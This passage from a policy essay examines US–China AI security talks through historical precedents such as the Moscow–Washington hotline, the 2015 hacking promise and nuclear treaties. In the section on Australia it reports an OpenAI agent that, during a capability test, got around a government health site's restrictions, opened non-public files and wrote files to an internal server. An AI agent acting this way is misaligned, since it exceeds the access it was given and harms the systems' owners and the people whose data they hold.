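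Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the relapse. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have got a diplomatic reward for a reorganisation it had already planned. Or it may have kept the promise while it benefited from doing so, and dropped it once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies. For AI, the first explanation implies that the United States would need some way to check what China is doing, while the second implies that even a sincere promise could lapse in the next trade dispute.

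The agreement did have one lasting effect beyond the two countries. China made similar promises to Australia, Britain and Canada, and accepted the same principle in a statement by the G20 group of large economies. A deal between two governments can therefore supply the wording for a wider one, although in this case compliance did not spread as far.

### India and the national security advisers

Friendly governments also set up direct channels, usually to get around their own ministries rather than to avoid a war. President Biden and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and their national security advisers launched it in January 2023. American export licences involve several departments, and Indian defence purchases can take many years. An adviser who sees the leader every day can ask each ministry why it has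 not made a decision.

The initiative soon had some results. In June 2023 the two governments started a programme to connect their defence start-ups, and the American company GE signed a memorandum with a state-owned Indian manufacturer to build fighter engines in India. In January 2025 Washington removed three Indian nuclear organisations from its list of restricted buyers. But the advisers could not negotiate a commercial contract, and the companies had still not signed one for the engines when Biden left office.

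iCET continued under President Trump but was renamed TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) when Modi visited him on 13 February 2025. According to India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, TRUST keeps iCET's work on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology and adds subjects such as critical minerals and biotechnology. The national security advisers still run it.

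Then the wider relationship broke down. In May 2025 Trump took credit for a ceasefire between India and Pakistan, and Indian officials contradicted him. In August he put a 50% tariff on Indian goods, half of it to punish India for buying Russian oil. CNAS's *Repairing the Breach* (2026) calls this a crisis, but finds that the two countries kept up their technology and defence ties. They renewed a ten-year defence agreement in October 2025. In February 2026 they announced a trade deal that cut the tariff to 18%, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition.

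The tariffs did hold up at least one defence sale. Negotiations over six American patrol aircraft stopped in August 2025, and India confirmed the purchase only after the trade deal. It is also hard to tell how much of the continuity came from the advisers' channel. American companies were investing heavily in Indian data centres for their own reasons and would probably have continued without TRUST.

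A direct technology channel is easier with India than with China because the United States wants India to have more advanced technology and tries to stop China from getting some of it. National security advisers can speed up a slow ministry, but a ministry that blocks chip sales to China is carrying out their policy.

### Why some channels get used

| Channel | Time to set up | Ordinary use | Under strain | What became of it |
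|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Eight months from the proposal of December 1962 to the first test | Constant tests, rare messages between leaders | 19 messages in six days in 1967 | Still in place, on newer equipment |
| Incidents at Sea | Four years from proposal to signature | Yearly reviews, complaints through attachés | The 1980 review went ahead | Reached its fiftieth year in 2022 |
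| Risk reduction centers | Six years from the first proposal to opening | Hundreds of notices a year under New START | Carried the cyber messages of 2016 | Outlived New START |
| US–Russia cyber line | Announced in June 2013 | No hotline messages for three years | Eight messages, and a Russian denial | One of the centers' 14 agreements by 2016 |
| US–China lines | Two months from agreement to opening for the leaders' line | Regular military meetings in 2026 | No answer in 2001, a refusal in 2023 | Still in place |
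| Promise on commercial hacking | Under four weeks from the first reports of sanctions | Hacking fell, mostly before the promise | Hacking revived as trade relations worsened | US officials called it broken by 2018 |
| US–India initiative | Eight months from announcement to launch | Licences and joint projects | Technology ties continued in 2025, though one aircraft sale stalled | Renamed TRUST |

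How long a channel took to set up is a poor predictor of how well it worked. The US–China leaders' line opened in two months, while the naval agreement took four years.

Frequent, routine use seems to help more. It keeps a line in working order and makes an unusual message less alarming. The 2016 blog article suggests that the White House chose the risk reduction center for its warning to Russia partly because the leaders' hotline would have seemed too dramatic. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the US and Chinese governments should get used to talking about AI before an emergency forces them to. But the habit may need to be specific to the subject. The risk reduction centers had been exchanging nuclear notices for 25 years when they took on the cyber line, which then went unused for three years.

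Clear rules also make it easier to complain about violations. Under the naval agreement, an American officer could say that a Soviet ship had broken a rule without accusing Moscow of wanting a war. Whether stealing a file broke the hacking agreement depended on the thief's motive, which outsiders could rarely establish. An AI agreement would be closer to the naval one if it required a warning within 24 hours whenever a company found that its agent had entered a computer in the other country. A duty to report "serious" incidents would lead to many more disputes, because the two sides could disagree about which incidents were serious.

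The person who receives a message also needs permission to answer it. Kosygin could reply within hours in 1967 because the Soviet leadership was in session throughout the war. The admirals could promise to change their own procedures. A duty officer in Beijing or Washington could not make a comparable promise about an AI company, but could have standing permission to confirm that a message had arrived, say that experts were checking it, and give a time for the next call. Neither government would concede much by allowing this, and American officials got less than that in the first hours after the 2001 collision.

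Moscow and Washington had frightened each other badly in 1962, and they may have kept rules and answered messages because they already wanted to avoid an accident, not because the procedures made them do so. Two governments without that wish could copy every procedure and still not answer calls. The Chinese refusal in 2023 supports this explanation. But the rules also mattered in the spring of 1980, when senior American officers wanted to postpone their meeting with the Soviets. They went to Moscow because the agreement required a review every year and a lawyer pointed out the consequences of missing one.

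## Can AI security talks be kept apart from other disputes?

To keep AI talks apart from their other disputes, the United States and China would need a narrow agenda, delegates who understand the technology, a staff and budget separate from the trade negotiations, and a promise not to cancel meetings to punish each other.

MacCarthy and Schonander would start the talks with hacking, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls and Chinese requests to use Mythos, which no American politician could easily grant. They also would not press China to stop releasing models that anyone can download, because Beijing would take that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

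They don't discuss who would pay for the talks or what should happen to them in a crisis. An official who handles both AI and tariffs will neglect AI when a tariff deadline approaches, and may be tempted to use one subject as leverage in the other.

Neither government could enforce a promise to keep meeting, but fixed dates would help. The US Navy went to Moscow in 1980 because its agreement required an annual review. If leaders have to arrange each meeting afresh, the talks can lapse without anybody cancelling them. It might be easier to keep a more limited promise that lets either government postpone the dialogue during a dispute, as long as both keep answering the incident channel.

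### Why would a government withhold talks?

Governments often link one subject to another so that they can use their stronger bargaining position on one to gain concessions on the other. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) attributes most of the well-known cases to this motive. President Nixon, for example, tied the return of Okinawa to Japan's textile exports.

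Linking AI security talks to other disputes can also benefit both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 5 points from an AI safety agreement and China loses 2, while China gains 5 from looser chip controls and the United States loses 2. One country would reject each deal on its own, but each gains 3 if they make both. Keeping the AI talks separate would rule out this trade. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations favours a trade of roughly this kind, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

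A government can also stop talking and wait for an offer, and it loses little by doing so if it doesn't much want the talks. Foreign Affairs' *Why China Won't Talk* (2023) argues that China kept its military from talking to the Americans because it knew the silence worried them, and hoped they would reduce their forces near China. In the spring of 2023, China refused a meeting of defence ministers until Washington lifted sanctions on the Chinese minister. President Biden said his administration was considering lifting them, and the State Department then had to walk back his remark.

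In the last six months of Trump's first term, China repeatedly asked to discuss crisis management because it feared that he would start a war over Taiwan. Beijing seems to seek military talks when it is frightened and withhold them otherwise. If Chinese leaders were afraid of losing control of an AI system, they would have more to lose by using AI talks as leverage.

When a government says how badly it wants talks, it may make them a better bargaining chip for the other side. In January 2021, John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, called climate change "a critical standalone issue" and said the United States and China had to "compartmentalize" (Terra Daily, *US will work with China on climate despite other differences*). A Chinese spokesman replied a day later that cooperation in specific areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" (The China Project, *Beijing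 rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations*, 2021). That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, similarly warned Kerry that a climate "oasis" surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too (China Daily, 2021).

China sometimes wants disputes kept separate. The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023) points out that it often asks India to keep their border dispute apart from the rest of the relationship, and asks the same of Southeast Asian countries over the South China Sea. In those cases China wants to protect its trade and diplomacy from its neighbours' complaints, but with Washington it often has more to gain from linking issues.

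### The suspensions of 2022 and 2024

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In response, on 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Most of these subjects had nothing to do with Taiwan. Pelosi did not work for the president, so even an administration that wanted to protect its talks could not have prevented every provocation.

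| Talks | Why China stopped them | What happened next | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | The presidents agreed to restart them in November 2022 | Three months |
| Defence policy | Pelosi's visit | Resumed in January 2024 | Seventeen months |
| Military safety at sea and in the air | Pelosi's visit | Resumed in April 2024 | Twenty months |
| Nuclear arms control | US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Still on hold in September 2024 | At least two months |

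The talks restarted only after the presidents stepped in. Biden and Xi revived the climate talks in Bali, according to E&E News' *U.S. and China revive stalled climate discussions*. A year later, at Woodside, they agreed to resume military talks, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. A three-month pause might not matter much to a climate negotiation, but an incident channel that closed for that long would be useless if an AI agent escaped in the meantime.

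In July 2024 a Chinese spokesman said Beijing would put off a new round of arms control talks because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. Since the previous round, on 6 November 2023, the United States had announced four packages of equipment for Taiwan worth just over $1 billion, according to figures in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The State Department replied that China was increasing the risk of an arms race and that the United States still wanted to talk.

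This second case is weaker evidence than it seems that talks can't be kept apart from other disputes. China had avoided official talks on its nuclear forces for years because it wanted to keep them secret, so the arms sales may have given it a convenient excuse. Climate change is a better test, because China suspended cooperation on it even though Wang had said this cooperation served both countries' interests.

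Some other talks went ahead. Defence officials met in Beijing in September 2024, two months after the halt in arms control talks. ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions* reports that they discussed Taiwan itself. That November, Biden and Xi issued their statement on AI and nuclear weapons. China therefore agreed with an American president on who should decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon while it refused to discuss arms control with American diplomats.

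Beijing's countermeasures in 2022 did not include suspending trade talks. It may have thought it would lose more than Washington by stopping them. Attaching the AI channel to trade might therefore make it safer, although most plans to insulate AI talks from other disputes would keep the two apart.

### The channel and the trade truce

The AI channel grew out of trade talks. Bessent, who according to Mint is the lead American official on relations with China, discussed AI, trade and investment with He Lifeng during the same round of talks in New York in September 2026. In The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, says that export controls were not on the agenda for AI. The two governments had therefore separated the subjects, at least formally, but the same officials handled both.

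The talks had already gone ahead despite one serious accusation. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to The Straits Times, and China called the charge groundless. Bessent and He met twelve days later.

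In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry expressed "resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

A more damaging measure followed on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it believed smugglers were using those countries to supply China. It also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in foreign data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power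 from rented foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling.

Officials wrote the chip rule at the direction of Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, according to a Commerce Department press release cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. An official in Bessent's position can at least judge how much pressure the talks can withstand. But He Lifeng can hardly treat AI safety as a separate subject when his American counterpart is also restricting China's supply of chips.

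China's foreign ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for "consultation and cooperation". The presidents met as planned, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

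Keeping the talks apart from other disputes could explain this, but so could a shared wish for calm. The trade truce itself depended on a tacit link between issues. The Business Times describes an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. The Americans had recently complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

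In May, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group predicted a calm year between the US and China, because both governments wanted time to become less dependent on each other before the next round of competition. She warned in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that a calm based on two leaders' preferences could end "at a leader's whim". At the time, Trump was holding back new export controls and delaying shows of support for Taiwan.

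By November he was no longer holding back on chips, and he and Xi still talked about AI, which is some evidence that AI talks can survive a technology dispute. But China suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 after disputes over Taiwan. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, "other than maybe Taiwan". A large US arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test for the AI channel.

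Beijing also had a reason to delay any retaliation. Global Times reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences under the new rule, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. The trade truce is due to expire in January. China could attend a summit in November and decide on retaliation once it knew how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. It could also withhold AI talks without an announcement by not agreeing to a date. For now, the wish for calm explains the channel's survival at least as well as its separation from other disputes does.

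### Should the talks cover chips?

MacCarthy and Schonander want talks without bargaining, so neither government would have a concession to take back when relations worsened. But a government can still suspend the talks themselves. China suspended its cooperation against drug smuggling in 2022, even though smuggling was still a problem.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI talks with China under Biden, also wants talks limited to safety, but his reason is that he thinks Beijing sees them mainly as a way to get technology. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the May summit, proposes combining talks with a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the gaps in chip controls. He put the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China might then fear American AI enough to accept limits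 on both countries' models, and would be more likely to keep its promises because it feared being caught.

Bessent holds a milder version of this view. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead.

McGuire's historical example only partly supports his plan. He notes that Washington and Moscow reached no substantive nuclear agreements until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed two within nine months. But the crisis had frightened both governments, while his plan relies on frightening only one. He is right that waiting for an AI equivalent of that crisis would be reckless, but a government that sees its rival increasing its lead might also cut corners on safety to catch up.

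Anthropic argues in a policy memo, described by Domino Theory, that if Chinese models catch up with American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products with less testing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors behind, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Paul Triolo replied that deeper safety talks might not survive a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes.

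Several Chinese experts also doubt that safety can be separated from restrictions on their industry. Xiao warned in September that repeated sanctions and counter-sanctions could undermine the dialogue, and asked both governments to avoid new ones just before a meeting. That would have been a fairly small concession, but Washington issued the chip rule three days before a summit. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left the Americans to shape most of the discussion.

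Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is stricter, saying in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that China would not accept risk assessments or technology reviews "defined unilaterally by the US". She also objects to using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has similarly warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

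Sun Chenghao is more hopeful about an incident channel. He told The Straits Times that it would require the two governments to recognise shared weaknesses, but not to trust each other first. Warnings will probably be easier than testing standards to keep separate from other disputes. A warning that an agent has escaped does not affect who may buy a chip, while a shared definition of a dangerous model could give Washington grounds to ban a Chinese one.

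Even a narrow agenda can favour one side. Before the September meeting, the Americans wanted to complain about distillation but not discuss export controls. Chinese officials could fairly ask why American companies' losses counted as AI security when Chinese companies' losses did not. Keeping both complaints in the trade talks would be more consistent, although Bessent and He would still have to deal with them.

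### Do official talks help a rival?

McGuire's evidence that China uses talks to obtain technology is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. A complaint doesn't get China any chips unless the Americans give in, and McGuire does not say that anyone gave away a secret there. He lists methods of acquiring technology including smuggling chips, renting computers and distilling models, none of which requires a diplomatic meeting.

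The exchange of testing methods that MacCarthy and Schonander want carries a more realistic risk, because a good test of hacking ability can also help a developer train a model to hack better. Officials could reduce the risk by describing what a test measures while keeping the questions and scores secret, but the exchange would then be less useful.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that talks show Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. Without them, she says, the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would give Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

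The two governments would probably learn different things from the talks. Almost all of China's leading models are open, so American testers can download them without diplomatic talks, but Chinese testers cannot download Mythos. China therefore has more to learn about models, and the United States has more to learn about official plans, unreleased systems and which dangers worry Beijing. Neither MacCarthy and Schonander's short agenda nor McGuire's would necessarily benefit both governments equally.

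### Could talks make both sides careless?

Some Chinese officials have long objected to military talks with the United States because they see them as a seat belt that encourages Americans to drive more recklessly, as Nathaniel Sher, then a Carnegie analyst, explained in Semafor's *What Beijing wants in exchange for returning Washington’s calls*. Colin Kahl gives a similar account from the American side in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon*, saying Beijing thought crisis communications would give Washington an excuse to create more crises.

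The objection that an incident channel could encourage risk-taking is reasonable in principle. Suppose there are 50 AI incidents a year and each has a 2% chance of leading to retaliation, for an average of one case of retaliation a year. A channel that cut the chance to 1% would halve that average. But if governments and companies felt safer and took enough extra risks to cause 100 incidents a year, the average would return to one.

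A hotline between two governments probably would not lead AI companies to double the risks they take. An admiral can take a hotline into account when deciding how close to sail to another country's coast, but an AI company deciding whether to run a dangerous test is more likely to be thinking about its competitors.

Governments may be more easily reassured. A president who faces demands for rules at home could point to the dialogue with China, even if it had produced no safeguards. McGuire also warns that nobody could verify an agreement limiting AI, and that China would be unlikely to keep one. A technical exchange that involves no promises avoids that problem, but it can still mislead, because each government will want to present its best methods rather than its usual ones.

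Thorbecke cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year. American delegates who heard about testing at one good Shanghai laboratory could easily overestimate the rest. Chinese delegates could make the same mistake if they heard about OpenAI's procedures for isolating its agents but not about what happened in July.

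Officials could correct this by exchanging accounts of accidents and failed tests, much as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did in their early memos. But governments have more to lose than academics do from admitting such failures, especially if the other government is considering sanctions on the company responsible.

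## What is lost when two states go around the multilateral system?

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out the other 191 UN members, including Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government website for health statistics. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the break-in on 23 September 2026, two days before the White House announced the incident channel.

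### Who would have warned Australia?

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of a test of its abilities. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent got around the site's restrictions on 18 June, opened non-public files and wrote others to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the site, using a public mailbox for software flaw reports, and the agency took another five days to tell Australia's signals intelligence service.

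OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes the company as calling the breach part of "an emerging global challenge".

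A US–China channel would not have helped Australia, because warnings sent through it would go to Beijing, not Canberra. Australia is a close American ally, and its AI safety institute works with the American one, but it got no earlier warning through those ties either.

The UN would not have warned Australia any sooner, because no UN body can make a company report an incident. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the UN's work on AI cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. For now, a two-state deal on incidents would not displace a better one. The deal could help other countries if Washington and Beijing promised to warn any government whose computers an escaped agent had entered, but neither has said it will.

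Australia would still have no say in what counts as an incident. If the two governments set the threshold high enough to exclude a break-in that exposed no patient records, companies may build their reporting systems around that threshold, and everyone else will have to accept it. R. David Edelman told Brookings that countries with fewer resources already feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

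Some of those rules come from the rivalry. Singapore signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November. Within a day, the new American chip rule covered shipments to companies there.

### Developers and users in other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates. That matters less today than it might in a few years, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. But using a leading model takes far less computing power than training one, so a group that wanted to misuse a model could download it and run it on rented machines in a third country.

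Models that anyone can download are the largest gap in a two-state deal, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Once a developer has released one, neither government can recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. A treaty with 193 members could not recall it either, but it could oblige all of them to prosecute misuse and help each other's investigators. The best chance to prevent harm is before release, when the two governments have most of the influence.

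If the two states used that influence, other countries would lose out. Participants at the July seminar that Tanner and colleagues describe said China had done more to help other countries build their own AI by releasing open models than through its diplomacy. Some companies were choosing Chinese models because American ones were too expensive or hard to get. An agreement to stop releasing the most capable open models might make everyone safer, but companies in Nairobi or Jakarta would lose tools they rely on, and their governments would have had no part in the decision.

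Gaps like this can also weaken a deal for the two countries that made it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated nearly 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch. China was not a party and kept building such missiles. In 2007 Washington and Moscow invited other countries to join the treaty, but none did. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it mainly cited a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty, but it also cited China's arsenal.

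### Agreements that nobody wrote down

A third country can't tell whether Washington and Beijing are keeping a promise if it doesn't know what they promised. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, which the UN then publishes. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no published text.

Informal promises can still work, and work quickly. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and Boris Yeltsin renewed the pledges for Russia the following month.

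American officials later accused Russia of not carrying out all of its pledges, and without inspections nobody could settle the argument. But Bush and Gorbachev at least listed in public speeches which weapons they meant. The presidents who met in Shenzhen could have done the same for AI without negotiating a treaty.

Formal treaties can end too. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, thirty years after ratifying it. But it had to give Russia six months' notice, which gave other governments time to object and prepare. A president can let an unwritten understanding lapse without telling anyone.

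### Why allies worry

In 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The promise affected an ally's defences, but he did not tell the Turkish government. West Germany had a similar grievance a few years later. The United States had been discussing a nuclear fleet that its NATO allies would share, but the Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed one, and Washington let the plan lapse. In 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "nuclear complicity" between the superpowers.

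The obvious worry today is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A president who wanted Chinese help on AI badly enough might delay shows of support for the island, as Trump did in the spring of 2026, or make a larger concession. But multilateral talks would protect Taiwan even less, because it isn't a UN member and would have no seat in them.

Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many of the countries in the American supply-chain coalition wanted reassurance that they would not lose access to American models. If Washington and Beijing agreed on which models were too dangerous to export, those countries could lose access under a definition that China had helped to write.

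Washington can reduce these fears by consulting its allies before it settles anything, though this takes longer. It did this for some of the talks on nuclear proliferation, and the West Europeans got changes to the treaty that mattered to them.

### The case for starting with two

Starting with an agreement between just the United States and China makes the most sense for rules about training and testing frontier models, because it would cover nearly all of the largest machines.

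Edelman told Brookings that these two countries also have the most to gain and the most to lose. He thinks international organisations can win over a broad and legitimate group of countries, but that governments have to weigh this against how quickly they need rules.

Other countries can benefit from such a deal without signing it. Japan and the Philippines are also safer if a phone call stops an American accident from turning into a war with China. Their governments may resent being left out and still prefer that the call takes place.

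It is unclear whether an agreement between two powers usually grows into one that includes all states. Supporters of starting with two powers can point to two nuclear treaties from the 1960s.

### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. By early 1963 they were stuck on how many inspections a year were needed to detect secret underground tests. The United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

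On 10 June Kennedy announced that the three governments would hold high-level talks in Moscow. The talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. They solved the problem of underground inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could detect from its own territory.

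The negotiators also had a text to work from, a draft of a partial nuclear test ban that the Americans and British had presented to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1962. Eight non-aligned countries on the committee, including India, Mexico and Sweden, had spent months pressing the nuclear powers to compromise. The ten days of talks in Moscow drew on years of work in this larger forum, which had failed to produce a treaty by itself.

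The three governments opened the treaty to everyone on 8 August, three days after signing it, and more than 100 countries signed within months. What many of these countries wanted most was less radioactive fallout in their air and milk, and they got it. But they had no chance to change the text, and any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. At a conference in 1991, a group of non-nuclear states tried to turn the treaty into a complete ban, but the United States and Britain opposed them and the attempt failed.

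The treaty reduced radioactive fallout far more than it slowed the arms race. France and China refused to sign it. China called it a fraud meant to preserve the big powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties moved their tests underground, where about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions to date have taken place.

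An AI agreement negotiated in ten days would probably also have to leave out its hardest part. The two governments might agree to report escaped agents, for example, and say nothing about open models. That could still be worth having, but the test ban suggests that a subject left out to save time may stay out for decades.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Outsiders had more influence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland had been asking the UN for such a treaty since 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft in 1965, then argued for more than a year, mostly about nuclear sharing in NATO. After settling this in private, they presented separate but identical drafts to the committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967.

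The superpowers left the article on inspections blank. Several of America's allies belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear agency, and wanted it to keep inspecting their civilian plants. The following January, the superpowers filled in the article with wording that let countries negotiate as a group with the IAEA over their inspections.

By then other countries had also won several changes:

| | Drafts of August 1967 | Final treaty of 1968 |
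|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | An aim in the preamble | A duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith", with no deadline |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to develop it | The same right, plus a duty on countries that can help others to do so |
| How long the treaty lasts | Without limit | A decision after 25 years on whether to extend it |

The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, less than ten months after the identical drafts appeared. Almost every country has since joined.

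Many non-nuclear states still resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. India refused to join because it considered this discriminatory, and it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The non-nuclear members have complained for decades that the five have not kept their disarmament commitments, and several of the treaty's review conferences have ended without agreement.

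The United States and the Soviet Union made concessions in 1967 because they needed other countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have been useless if only countries that already had nuclear weapons signed it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not depend on other countries in the same way, and its only parties were ever the two superpowers and the Soviet successor states.

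By the same reasoning, an AI agreement might spread if the two states need other governments' help to carry it out. To keep powerful models away from terrorists, the United States and China would need help from police and regulators in most of the world, so other governments could ask for something in return, such as access to models for defending their own computers. The two countries could keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons without help, so they would have little reason to bargain with others over that.

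Two successful treaties are weak evidence that agreements between rivals usually spread, since people remember these two because they spread. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking also spread beyond the two countries that made it, but more in written commitments than in practice.

### Groups between two and all

Governments have also formed three groups that deal with AI and have more than two members but far fewer than the UN. None of them includes both the United States and China.

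| | Members | Main purpose | Results by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten, including the United States and the European Union | Better ways to test AI systems | A first joint guide for testers |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026, led by the United States | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI | Non-binding declarations and five proposed working groups |
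| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, led by China | Civilian AI, above all in developing countries | A founding agreement, which China has ratified |

The safety institutes have the most technical of the three jobs. They formed their network in 2024 and later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by AISI, the British member, lists the others as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network's first guide, finished around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out the most a model can do.

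The guide took ten friendly members about two years, which suggests the US–China exchange of testing methods will not be quick either. But the network has published the guide, so Chinese testers can use it without joining. An American delegation could bring it to Beijing as a starting point, though Chinese officials might object to a standard they had no part in writing.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, has a different aim. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China over AI supply chains. In its latest declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the United States and nine partners promise to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" without naming any.

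Only ten countries signed it, fewer than half of those that had joined Pax Silica by June. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, even though the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. The signatories couldn't agree on what to call the technology, and according to a footnote, some of them use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. One of the five working groups will deal with AI security and resilience, so the coalition may yet address incidents. Participants at the July seminar wondered what the coalition had to offer, since it had published no framework or plan.

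China objected the next day. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman warning against "forming exclusive groupings". China and the United States had announced their own AI dialogue less than two months earlier.

China's own organisation is open to every country, at least formally. Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation will concentrate on practical help for developing countries. Magliveras notes that its charter limits it to civilian AI, so it could not set rules for autonomous weapons.

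WAICO could make decisions faster than the autonomous weapons talks. Its members must try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided two-thirds of the members are present. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18 could pass a decision. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, so one more after China's and Russia's would be enough. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then start work with hardly any members.

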